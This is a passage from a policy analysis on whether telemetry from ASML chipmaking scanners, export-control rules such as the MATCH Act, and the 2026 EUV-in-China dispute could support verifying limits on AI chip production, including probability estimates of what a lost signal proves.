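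Descriptions of fabs as air-gapped are still common. Hagiwara writes that many semiconductor production environments remain air-gapped or use standalone systems, though it has a reason to emphasise them because it makes a malware scanner for machines with no network connection. Fujimura, whose company does not sell such a product, gave a similar account in 2020. But the speakers SEMI quotes in 2026 treated isolation as a past practice and said that modern fabs need much closer links between machines, office systems and cloud services.

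The best evidence of working connections comes from PDF Solutions, the owner of secureWISE. When it agreed to buy the system in February 2025, the company said that more than 100 equipment vendors used it to connect to and control their machines in over 190 fabs. A month later, it said that over 90% of the world's 300-millimetre fabs had secureWISE installed. All advanced AI chips come from 300-millimetre wafers, so these fabs matter most to a verifier. Both figures are a seller's claims about its own product, and both count fabs rather than machines, so a fab would count as connected if just one of its 1,500 machines used the system.

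Even if accurate, the published figures don't rule out that the most important fabs are among the unconnected ones. If about 190 connected fabs make up at least 90% of the total, at most about 21 fabs are unconnected, and a similar number of facilities could work below 14 nanometres in 2023. The two groups are unlikely to coincide, because advanced fabs depend most heavily on vendor support.

ASML says that its customers have more than 5,000 of its lithography machines, but not how many of them report remotely. secureWISE supports every ASML machine, but that shows only that each could be connected. The student project at TU Eindhoven described event logs from thousands of ASML machines. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, ASML was receiving logs from perhaps 40% of its machines or more, though it's unclear from the project page whether every log arrived over a network.

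The chief executive of Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, said on the company's *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that more than 37,000 chambers in the field were connected to its AIx monitoring software. A chamber is a sealed compartment in which a machine processes wafers, and one machine often has several. The company did not give the total number of chambers, so the connected share is unknown. It also did not say whether the data leaves the fab, and software of this kind could run on the fab's own servers. The figure does not include scanners, which Applied Materials does not make.

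Many fabs seem to have had outside connections that they were not fully using before the pandemic. Chipmakers' use of remote diagnostic software more than doubled between February and April 2020, when the pandemic stopped engineers from travelling, and stayed at record levels in May and June, according to SEMI figures that LaPedus cites. Few fabs could have designed, approved and secured a new outside connection in two months, so most of the increase probably came from fabs that opened an existing connection more often, or to more people.

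The leading chipmakers disclose little about their own arrangements. Intel's Bond described access controls in general terms. TSMC has described its defences against malware, but not whether its scanners report to ASML continuously, only during repairs, or at all. Bloomberg's sources said ASML can shut down TSMC's EUV machines with a remote command, which would require some connection, but the claim is too vague to establish one. Samsung's rules for vendors aren't public. PDF Solutions has announced that an unnamed foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, will let it use secureWISE to support and maintain inspection machines remotely.

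The evidence therefore best supports the view that 300-millimetre fabs normally have a filtered outside connection, though how much passes through it, and when, varies widely. Air gaps seem more likely in older fabs, in mask shops and around individual machines with obsolete software. The public record does not show whether the scanners in any particular advanced fab report continuously. PDF Solutions does not break its figures down by country. In China, export controls also restrict what foreign vendors may do, so the fab is not the only party that can close the connection.

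## What service restrictions did to contact with scanners in China

A vendor can stay in regular contact with a scanner only while its engineers can legally work on it. Since October 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have each limited what their companies may do for advanced fabs in China, and the US Congress may soon pass a stricter law. Officials designed these rules to slow Chinese chipmaking, but the rules also affect which vendors still have contact with the scanners that a verifier would most want to watch.

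### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted equipment exports and also required "US persons" to get a licence to supply or service equipment at a Chinese fab that made advanced chips, even if the equipment was foreign and had no American parts. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly 16 nanometres and below. The term "US persons" covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

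The rule did not bind Dutch or Japanese engineers. American toolmakers withdrew staff from affected fabs. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its other engineers could continue, as could those of Nikon, a Japanese company that also makes immersion scanners. A Chinese fab could therefore lose support from the makers of its etching and inspection machines within days and still have its scanners serviced. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, which eased the restriction for ASML but not for American toolmakers.

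Two US allies, Japan and the Netherlands, introduced their own licensing rules in 2023. Japan's took effect in July and covered a range of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands had kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, and its new rule, which took effect in September, required ASML to get a licence before exporting its more capable immersion DUV scanners. The government could still approve these exports, and the rule had little effect on scanners that Chinese fabs already owned.

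The Dutch government extended its controls to those installed machines in September 2024, when it began requiring licences for two older immersion models and made clear that ASML also needed a licence to export spare parts and software updates for the controlled scanners. Engineers could still visit, but they couldn't finish a repair if they were unable to order the replacement part.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, complains that these dates left a two-year gap in which Chinese firms bought as much as they could. By AEI's figures, Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024. BIS tightened its own rules again in December 2024, including by restricting software that lets an owner reconfigure a DUV scanner to split fine patterns across several exposures. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the US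 government has made no substantive update since.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties responded with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's page on the bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

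The bill originally would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and named five Chinese chip firms as restricted. It gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which Washington would extend its own rules to their companies' products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, described it as prohibiting both the sale and the servicing of critical tools at advanced Chinese fabs.

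The committee softened the bill with the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which moved the deadline to 240 days and replaced the ban on servicing with a licence requirement. In June, the bill's sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which kept both changes. Under that text, if an ally has not matched US controls by the deadline, the US Commerce Department must require a licence for all servicing of covered machines in key Chinese fabs, whoever does the work. A machine is covered if it has any American content or contains a chip presumed to depend on American technology. ASML gets light sources from Cymer, a company in California, so its scanners would be covered.

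A licence requirement may amount to a ban. The June text would require officials to certify each year that they review applications to service these fabs "under the same standard" as applications to export to them. That standard is a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. If the final law keeps this wording, ASML could apply to repair a scanner at SMIC but should expect to be turned down.

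The June text also exempts existing fabs in China whose owners are based elsewhere. For example, TSMC's Nanjing fab could keep its vendors, while SMIC's fabs might lose theirs. This split would be bad for a verifier, because the exempt fabs belong to companies that other governments can already pressure.

Supporters want to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed from congressional leaders on 3 December 2026. It reports a deadline for allies of 150 days rather than 240, and says the servicing rule would require US permission rather than ban servicing outright. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December, so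 the deadline and the standard for licences could both still change.

The Dutch government opposed the bill in November. Its foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond a country's borders "are unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The Dutch parliament wrote to US lawmakers in early December, and The Hague Insider reported on 5 December that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

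### Whether receiving a log counts as servicing

A scanner in Shanghai could technically send its log to ASML every night without ASML sending anything back, though most connections carry traffic both ways. Whether this is legal under a service restriction depends on what "servicing" means.

The June text defines the term broadly, covering any servicing of equipment, "whether in-person or remote". Its examples include testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting and updating software, but not receiving data. If an ASML engineer reads the log and tells the fab which part has failed, that is remote diagnosis, and ASML would need a licence even though no command or file entered the fab. Storing the log without telling the fab anything would probably not count as servicing.

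Many cases would fall in between. ASML's software might scan the log automatically and alert the fab when a lamp is wearing out. An engineer might study logs from Chinese scanners to improve the next model, which would benefit the Chinese fab only if it later received the improvement. A regulator could reasonably treat the alert as diagnosis but not the research, though the text is unclear on both.

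The rules already in force give little more guidance. The 2022 US rule restricts servicing by US persons, and the Dutch rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave the Netherlands, whereas a log file from a Chinese fab would enter the country. It is less clear whether advice can be sent back to the fab, since detailed instructions for adjusting a controlled scanner could count as an export of technology.

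PDF Solutions, which runs the private network that carries ASML's remote sessions, is a Californian company and so a US person. ASML's Dutch engineers could be free to work on a scanner while PDF Solutions had to ask its lawyers whether it could keep carrying their connection. Its published figures are not enough to determine whether it has stopped serving any Chinese fab for this reason.

Companies could also stop collecting data that they are legally allowed to collect. ASML would risk penalties if it misjudged what the rules allow, and would gain little from logs that it could not act on. The fab would gain nothing by sending them. The simplest way to prevent this would be for governments to issue a licence that expressly lets vendors receive and store logs from restricted fabs, and to say separately whether vendors may respond to them.

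### What probably happened to the data links

AEI argues in detail for cutting off service but does not say whether any scanner in China has lost or kept its data link to ASML. That has to be inferred from the rules and from what vendors were still doing.

AEI wrote in April 2026 that ASML itself often maintains these machines on site in China. That was more than a year after the last major change in the rules, so ASML's engineers were presumably still servicing a good number of immersion scanners. The Dutch government's strong objection to the MATCH Act suggests the same, because it would have little reason to object so strongly to a limit on work that had already ended. Engineers who service a scanner can normally read its log, so where ASML still sends them, it probably still receives some data, either over a network or on a drive that an engineer carries out.

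This doesn't show that any scanner reports continuously. A fab can admit an engineer twice a year and keep the network connection closed in between, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a fab whose scanners stay connected. The inference is also weakest for the fabs that matter most. SMIC's most advanced lines are the most likely to have trouble getting licences for parts, and SMIC has more to hide there than an ordinary Chinese fab making car chips.

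The restrictions have probably reduced remote contact with American machines more than with ASML's scanners. An American toolmaker that is barred from servicing a fab has no obvious use for its data, and BIS could regard continued monitoring as support. Applied Materials and its American competitors have therefore probably had little or no remote contact with machines in China's most advanced fabs since late 2022. Data from etching and deposition machines could help a verifier check the scanners, because a wafer that goes through a scanner also has to go through them. If a fab understated its scanner passes, the counts from its etching machines might not match. The American rule has probably removed much of that check while leaving ASML able to get the scanners' own records.

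### Reasons for a Chinese fab to disconnect

A fab can cut a scanner's remote connection from its side, and Chinese fabs have several reasons unrelated to exceeding a production limit for doing so.

Some restrictions come from Chinese law. Under a national standard published in 2022, operators of critical information infrastructure should keep its maintenance inside China, and follow other national rules if they need maintenance from abroad. The government doesn't publish a list of the facilities it considers critical, so it is unclear which fabs the standard covers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Sending ASML a log for a repair is different, but a fab might hesitate if it thought the log could reach an American export control agency. A verifier would need the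 Chinese government's explicit consent for data to leave the country.

The reported remote shut-off for EUV machines would also give the owner of a DUV scanner reason to worry if ASML services it over the same kind of connection. Chinese officials take this kind of risk seriously. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

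According to AEI, Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for upgrading DUV scanners since the US restricted the relevant software. The log of a scanner modified without authorisation might show a replaced component, altered software or an unusual pattern of exposures. If ASML saw the log, it might refuse further service or feel obliged to inform the Dutch government. The scanner's owner would therefore have a strong reason to withhold the log, even if the fab was complying with a limit on output.

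If an independent Chinese company can keep a scanner running with parts from other machines, the fab has less need for a connection to the Netherlands. The repairer would still need the scanner's log, but could read it inside the fab. A verifier could in principle ask the repairer for service records, though a Chinese repair firm would be under the same government as the fab.

Export controls can also push a fab towards isolating its scanners for ordinary security reasons. When a government blocks updates to a scanner, the vendor can no longer keep it secure, so the fab has good reason to disconnect it. Blocking an update meant to improve printing accuracy would have much the same effect if the update also fixed a security flaw.

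For now, the cost of an idle scanner gives a fab a reason to keep some connection to ASML, even if its managers distrust ASML. If ASML is no longer allowed to help, the fab loses that reason but still has its reasons to disconnect.

### How many scanners are in China

Published figures for the number of ASML machines in China differ, partly because they cover different machines. ASML said in 2023 that nearly 1,400 of its machines were installed there, including machines that measure wafers as well as scanners. That is the best available figure for the total, because ASML installs the machines, but it is three years old and the total must now be higher. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, puts the number of ASML systems operating in China at over 300. That is much too low for all of ASML's machines but plausible for immersion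 scanners alone.

AEI estimates that China has "several hundred" immersion scanners. It also estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 in 2024, by applying China's 70% share of sales to the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide. Purchases on that scale make a total of 300 or more plausible. Nobody has published an exact count or a list of locations.

A small part of this fleet could supply a large AI chip programme. AEI calculates that one of these scanners, running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, could make 2.4 million passes a year. It reports that a 7-nanometre processor takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen of the hardest layers need two to four exposures each on DUV machines. That comes to roughly 100 passes per wafer.

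AEI also reports that Huawei aims to make 1.6 million processor dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, in 2026. Suppose that each wafer holds 60 dies and that only one in five works, the low yield AEI quotes for SMIC's 5-nanometre process:

- 60 × 0.2 = 12 working dies per wafer
- 1,600,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 133,000 wafers
- 133,000 × 100 ≈ 13.3 million passes
- 13.3 million ÷ 2.4 million ≈ 5.6 scanners

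Six scanners running nonstop could do all the printing, or 17 if they spent only a third of their time on this work. These figures are illustrative, and a real fab would spread the passes over several kinds of scanner. Still, a verifier that could see 95% of 300 immersion scanners would miss 15, which could be nearly enough for Huawei's whole target.

### Denying service or keeping sight of the machines

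AEI argues that export controls came too late to stop China from acquiring scanners, and that servicing should therefore be banned. It says these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML's help could keep the existing fleet running indefinitely, so blocking new sales would do little about the chips China can already make. AEI wants Congress to have the Commerce and State Departments work with allies, above all the Netherlands, to end servicing for any DUV scanner capable of near-frontier work, whichever company owns it. If diplomacy fails, it wants the US to restrict the American parts and software used in repairs.

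CNAS says restrictions only work if the allies act together, since no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. This fits what happened after 2022, when American companies lost work that ASML and Japanese firms could still do.

How fast the scanners would degrade is uncertain. IO+ states that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese fabs' yields would fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Advanced production would plausibly suffer early, because splitting a layer across several exposures requires the scanner to align each one very precisely with the last. A machine that has drifted too far for that work might still print simpler chips for years. A fab could move its best remaining scanners to AI chips and strip others for parts.

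If a ban put nine out of ten of China's immersion scanners out of use, 30 of 300 would remain. By the calculation above, those 30 could make Huawei's 1.6 million dies in about a fifth of their time, provided they stayed accurate enough. A ban would therefore have to disable nearly the whole fleet, or ruin its accuracy, to prevent production on that scale. It could still make the chips more expensive and stop the industry from growing much beyond that scale, which is closer to what its supporters want.

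ASML and the Dutch government oppose the bill mostly on economic grounds and on principle. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that limits on sales would only lead Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster, according to Stanciuc. The Dutch government says each country should set its own export rules and, according to IO+, prefers to decide licences case by case. IO+ also warns that complying with US restrictions could expose ASML to legal action under China's Blocking Rules, which allow Beijing to penalise companies that follow certain foreign sanctions.

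ASML also has a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to read its argument about Chinese rivals with some care. China provided about a third of its revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ reports Dassen's estimate that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15%. That is most of the revenue ASML expects from China in 2026, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales as well as lost repair work. The argument may still be right. China has been funding its own lithography industry for years, and a fab that can't get a foreign scanner repaired has more reason to buy a domestic one, which would involve no foreign vendor.

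AEI lists lost revenue for allies, friction with the Netherlands and Chinese retaliation as drawbacks of its proposals, but not the loss of information from service visits. If ASML visits each of 300 immersion scanners twice a year, its engineers make nearly 12 visits a week. At each one, someone who doesn't work for the fab sees that the machine is still there, learns roughly how heavily it has been used, and may notice changes that ASML didn't make. A ban on parts and service would end these visits and probably close any data link kept open for repairs.

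The information ASML gets from servicing scanners in China doesn't currently go to a verifier, and ASML may keep most of it confidential. It would mainly be useful for a future agreement. Governments could count and monitor scanners much more easily if the vendor had serviced them continuously than if nobody outside China had seen them for five years. In that time, owners could move machines between fabs, dismantle some and modify others, and a verifier would have to rely on the owners' account of what had happened.

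If no agreement is likely, this loss may be worth accepting. A government that expects to rely on denial has little use for a count of passes if it can't enforce a limit on them, and intelligence agencies have other ways to estimate Chinese output. The loss is harder to justify if the United States and China might agree within a few years to limit production, because the ban would weaken the monitoring such a deal would need but leave enough scanners working that the deal would still be necessary.

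A licensing rule would leave more room than a ban for trading repairs for data. Governments could license ASML to repair a scanner on condition that the fab releases the machine's log and lets engineers check its serial number and location, which the fab might otherwise refuse to do. The June text would make this difficult if officials had to presume denial, and it lets the Commerce Department extend the deadline for allies only once, by up to 60 days. But the law would expire after five years, and even a presumption of denial allows exceptions, which negotiators could request for such a trade.

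## Whether a lost signal is evidence of anything

In 2026, US officials suspected that one of ASML's EUV scanners had reached China. ASML replied, in part, that it would notice if one of these machines lost contact. This appears to be the only public case of anyone using scanner telemetry to argue that a machine has not moved.

### The dispute over an EUV scanner in China

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines might be in China, in violation of export restrictions. Bloomberg's Hawkins and Leonard reported this on 19 June 2026 in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, citing people familiar with the talks. The reporters could not establish what had prompted the concern or what information would settle it.

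After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington, where Bloomberg saw it. ASML counted 314 EUV machines operating worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" among its EUV machines, and that customers can't remove or relocate one without its help because the machines need specialised handling.

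Several senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML was not acting in good faith. They alleged that it had shipped to China components that could go into an EUV machine, as well as equipment for transporting such machines. They declined to show the evidence because of its sensitivity, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine.

ASML denied shipping an EUV machine or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. This may not contradict what the officials said about components, because a part that fits both DUV and EUV scanners could be used in an EUV machine without being specially designed for it. Exporting such a part might also be legal. The Dutch foreign ministry said that components need a licence if they explicitly fall under its rules, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Reuters'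 Shah, Dey and Peverieri. The transport equipment is harder to explain this way, since the officials said it was for moving EUV machines.

Most outside commentary was sceptical. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs extensive installation and calibration. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that one had slipped into China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, noted that American officials had aired the same suspicion before without producing evidence. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China* argues that ASML would be close to committing "corporate suicide" if it risked its export licence for one Chinese customer. That is a good argument against a deliberate sale by ASML but a weaker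 one against diversion by somebody else.

The dispute has since faded without a resolution. On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters that any investigation would be a matter for customs and that the government had not started one. Foreign ministry officials described the article as sharing "rumours" in an internal note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026). A week later, answering written questions from parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that there was no enforcement action at that time and declined to disclose whether Washington had shared any evidence. He also agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls.

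By November the argument had moved to the MATCH Act, and Sjoerdsma joined the Dutch objections to it, telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). American officials do not appear to have published any evidence of an EUV machine in China.

### What ASML's claim covers

If ASML can notice any of its EUV machines losing contact, all of them must normally be in contact. That is more than ASML had disclosed about any other group of its scanners, and it suggests that the fabs with the most valuable processes allow a regular connection. But ASML made the claim in its own defence, in a document that few people have seen. The quoted words do not specify how often the machines report, or whether "connectivity" means that a scanner is sending data or only that the fab's server is reachable. TechSpot's *The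 Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) states in its subtitle that ASML can track every EUV system in real time, but the words it quotes would also be true if ASML collected one file a day from each machine and detected a lost connection a day late.

The claim is strongest for the 314 operating machines. To move one to China, someone would have to disconnect it, take it apart and fly it out, and it could not send a signal while in pieces. ASML's engineers, who service these machines constantly, would also notice it was missing.

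Nobody expects a signal from the 26 decommissioned machines. In TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, a May 2026 interview, Fouquet claimed that ASML knows where all its EUV machines are, saying that it tracks the ones in use and that the others were "dismantled and came back to us". The evidence for those 26 is therefore ASML's record of returns. A verifier would want to know their serial numbers, when they came back and what happened to their major parts, none of which ASML has published. A machine still in crates at a customer's site would also send no signal, so a verifier would need records for it too.

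Spare parts, such as a mirror or a light source in a warehouse, also send no signal. The US officials' specific allegation concerned components and transport equipment, so ASML's ability to detect a lost connection has no bearing on it.

ASML also can't detect a machine it never built. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had developed a prototype EUV machine, built by a team of former ASML engineers. Fouquet dismissed such reports, saying that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without having one and that ASML had kept its staff in China away from EUV documents and training. His argument does not rule out a prototype built by engineers who learned about EUV elsewhere and then moved to China. ASML's document could be accurate even if the prototype exists, because the document's title refers only to an "ASML EUV System".

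Chinese DUV machines may soon matter more than the prototype for a limit on chip production, and there would be no reason for them to send data to ASML. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group leads an effort to mass-produce immersion scanners, with five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. By the earlier calculation, about six ASML immersion scanners running nonstop could do the printing for Huawei's 2026 target. If the Chinese machines worked at a quarter of that speed, 22 of the 25 planned could do the same, provided they printed as accurately, which is doubtful for a new design.

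Old machines can also be hard to track. In 2024 the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that Russia was making chips for weapons with old ASML machines. Members of parliament asked how many were in operation there. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government declined to give the number or the types because a company's past exports are confidential. Machines that old probably never had a live connection. The government's refusal also suggests that a verifier could not rely on a government to list the machines that should be sending signals.

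### The weight of a silence

A silence is a period in which expected telemetry does not arrive, whatever the cause. How strongly it points to cheating depends on how much more often it happens at fabs that cheat than at fabs that don't:

weight of a silence = P(silence if cheating) ÷ P(silence if honest)

P is a probability over a fixed period, such as a week. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. Nobody has published measured values for scanners, so all the probabilities below are assumptions.

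Suppose a scanner that normally reports without a break loses its connection for innocent reasons in 1% of weeks, and that a fab printing undeclared wafers would cut the connection 90% of the time. A lost signal is then 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 times as likely if the fab is cheating as if it is honest.

A verifier never receives telemetry from an air-gapped fab, whether or not the fab is cheating. The probability of missing data is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the verifier learns nothing from the missing data.

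To find the chance of cheating after a signal is lost, the verifier multiplies the ratio by the odds it gave to cheating before the silence, which might be based on satellite images, purchases of materials or the fab's past conduct. If it had thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, the odds were 1 to 999. A ratio of 90 raises them to 90 to 999, which is a chance of about 8%, not 90%. The table gives the result for other starting points and ratios.

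| Chance of cheating before the silence | Afterwards, if the ratio is 90 | Afterwards, if the ratio is 3 | Afterwards, if the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 25% | 10% |

The length of the silence also matters. An honest fab might go an hour without sending data every week, but it would rarely go a whole week without sending any. A verifier that sets a longer alarm threshold, the length of silence after which it must respond, therefore gets a higher ratio and fewer false alarms, but it responds later. The scanner in the earlier illustration could print enough for 180 finished wafers for each day the verifier waited.

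ASML used the same reasoning in reverse when it took the lack of any lost signal as evidence that no machine had been moved. Suppose ASML would notice a machine leaving the network 90% of the time. The chance that it noticed nothing would be 0.1 if somebody had moved a machine, and close to 1 if nobody had. The ratio is about 0.1, so noticing nothing should cut the odds that a machine was moved to about a tenth of their previous value.

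American officials, however, had only ASML's word that it had noticed nothing. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that ASML would hide a missing machine. If a machine had moved, ASML would deny it 28% of the time, with 20% from concealment and 8% from honestly failing to notice (0.8 × 0.1). The ratio rises to 0.28, which makes the denial much weaker evidence that no machine moved. Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect system would only lower the ratio to 0.2. Officials who accused ASML of acting in bad faith presumably put the chance of concealment above 20%.

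A verifier could avoid this problem by receiving the telemetry directly, or by checking samples of it against the vendor's reports. It would then depend less on the honesty of a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

### Why a baseline has to come first

The only good source for the assumed 1% is a record of how often scanners have gone silent for innocent reasons. An agreement would therefore need a period of regular reporting before anyone could treat a lost signal as evidence of a violation.

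That period could be long. If a scanner goes silent in 1% of weeks, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 weeks without a gap. A verifier would therefore need about 300 unbroken weeks from one scanner, nearly six years, to be 95% confident that its rate of silent weeks was no higher than 1%. Pooling scanners would be faster, since a fab with 30 of them would supply 300 scanner-weeks in ten weeks.

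Pooling works only if the scanners fail independently, which they often don't. If the fab's remote-access server breaks down, all 30 lose their connection at once, so ten weeks of data cover only ten weeks of that server's operation. To learn about shared failures, the verifier would have to combine records from many fabs with similar connections. ASML may already have such records for EUV. If its claim is right, its 314 operating machines give it more than 16,000 machine-weeks of data a year.

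A baseline would be most useful to a production limit for ASML's DUV machines in China. If the MATCH Act ends ASML's service work there and ASML closes any connections it still has, every affected fab would lose its connection at once for a reason unrelated to its output, and the ratio would drop to 1 for all of them. Sjoerdsma has warned that the bill might stop ASML from doing business in China at all, in which case ASML could lose contact even with fabs that are willing to report.

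A baseline can also go out of date. If honest fabs unplugged their scanners in a crisis for fear of a remote shut-off, and this raised the chance of losing an honest fab's signal from 1% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 4.5.

If a fab that has never reported refused a request to start, the refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, since honest fabs also have good reasons to protect their process secrets. If half of honest fabs and 90% of cheating ones refused, a cheating fab would be only 1.8 times as likely to refuse as an honest one. It would be better for the agreement to make reporting a condition of making AI chips, as the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does for monitoring in general. The verifier would then not have to infer anything from a refusal.

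### How a party could weaken the alarm

A government or company that expected to cheat later could start by making lost signals common while its fab still obeyed every production limit. It might schedule frequent network maintenance, delay repairs to the remote-access server, or adopt a security policy that closed outside connections whenever staff found something suspicious. If the scanners lost contact in 30% of weeks, the ratio would fall from 90 to 3. Bad equipment could produce the same record, so the verifier could not treat a high outage rate as proof of intent to deceive.

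An agreement could limit downtime, as is usual for unreliable equipment. It could allow each scanner three days a month without a signal, for example, and require a visit after the fourth, whatever the explanation. The verifier would not need to decide whether an outage was deliberate, and the inspected party would have a reason to keep its network working. But a party that wanted to cheat would know how much it could hide. At 180 finished wafers a day, three days without a signal would cover 540 wafers, or 18% of the 3,000 a month that the illustrative agreement permits. To close that gap, the verifier would have to read the scanner's log for the missing days once the connection was back.

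A careful cheat might leave the scanner connected. The assumed 90% describes someone who needs the scanner to stop reporting. Anyone who moves a scanner to a secret site has to disconnect it, but a fab that exceeds its limit has other options. It can report every pass but overstate how many passes each wafer takes, it can print the extra wafers on a machine that nobody monitors, or it can alter the log before sending it.

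Suppose the verifier thinks that only one cheating fab in five would cut the connection, and that the rest would go silent as often as honest fabs, with a chance of 0.01. The chance of a silence from a cheating fab is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.21, so the ratio of the two chances is about 21. If no cheating fab ever cuts the connection, the ratio is 1. It could fall below 1, because a cheating fab might take care to keep its scanners online to avoid a visit. A silence would then be slight evidence that the fab is honest.

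Cheats who know that a lost signal triggers an alarm are the most likely to avoid setting it off. The alarm can still be useful because avoiding it is difficult. Someone who moved a scanner would have to leave behind a computer that sent convincing logs, and keep it running until the next engineer arrived to service the missing scanner. An operator who keeps a fab online while overproducing has to keep false declarations consistent with the fab's purchases, its shipments and the work of its other machines. Even if the alarm never goes off, it may have forced a cheat into methods that inspectors have a better chance of uncovering.

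A lost signal is much better evidence that somebody has moved a scanner than that a fab has made too many chips. ASML used it to detect moved scanners, but a production limit would mostly need it to detect overproduction.

### Faults, excuses and accusations

A signal can be lost for many innocent reasons, and a cheat can use them as cover. If a fab cuts its connection for two days and later blames a failed switch, the verifier may find the story unlikely but have no way to disprove it.

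Deterrence can be much weaker when a verifier can't prove that a silence was deliberate. Suppose a party would gain 10 by cheating and lose 100 if exposed. If it weighs the two, it should be deterred once the chance of exposure is above 10%. If the verifier notices 90% of deliberate silences but can prove only one in 20 of those to be deliberate, the chance of exposure is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The party would then expect to gain 10 and lose 4.5, so the monitoring would fail to deter it despite detecting most silences.

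Repeated silences are stronger evidence than a single one. Two independent silences with a likelihood ratio of 90 each would have a combined ratio of 8,100, but faults cluster, because a server that has failed once may well fail again before someone finds the cause. If an honest fab that has just had an outage has a 30% chance of another soon afterwards, the second silence has a ratio of only 3, and the combined ratio is 270. That is still a good reason to look harder at a fab whose connection keeps failing after it has reported a repair.

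If a verifier tried to end the excuses by treating every unexplained silence as a violation, about 11 of every 12 fabs it accused would be innocent under the first set of assumptions, with a ratio of 90 and a prior chance of 1 in 1,000. Governments would not put up with that for long. They might stop believing true accusations, or leave the agreement because they could not comply even when they tried.

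The dispute over the EUV machine shows how badly an accusation can go when the accuser cannot show its evidence. American officials claimed to have proof but would not release it, which left ASML trying to prove a negative, as Gore-Langton and others observed. The Dutch government had no public grounds for acting and did not act. Telemetry could be better evidence than secret intelligence, because both sides can see that a signal has stopped without either revealing a source. That advantage depends on both sides having the records, but in 2026 ASML had them and American officials had only a summary.

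### What an alarm could justify

A verifier can ask about a lost signal without being sure of cheating. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 90, the chance of cheating after a silence is about 8%, which is too low for a finding of breach but high enough to justify asking what happened and when the scanner will be back online. The fab's staff can usually find the cause and could send the relevant records within a day or so. A dishonest fab could invent such records, so a good explanation should lower the verifier's suspicion without removing it.

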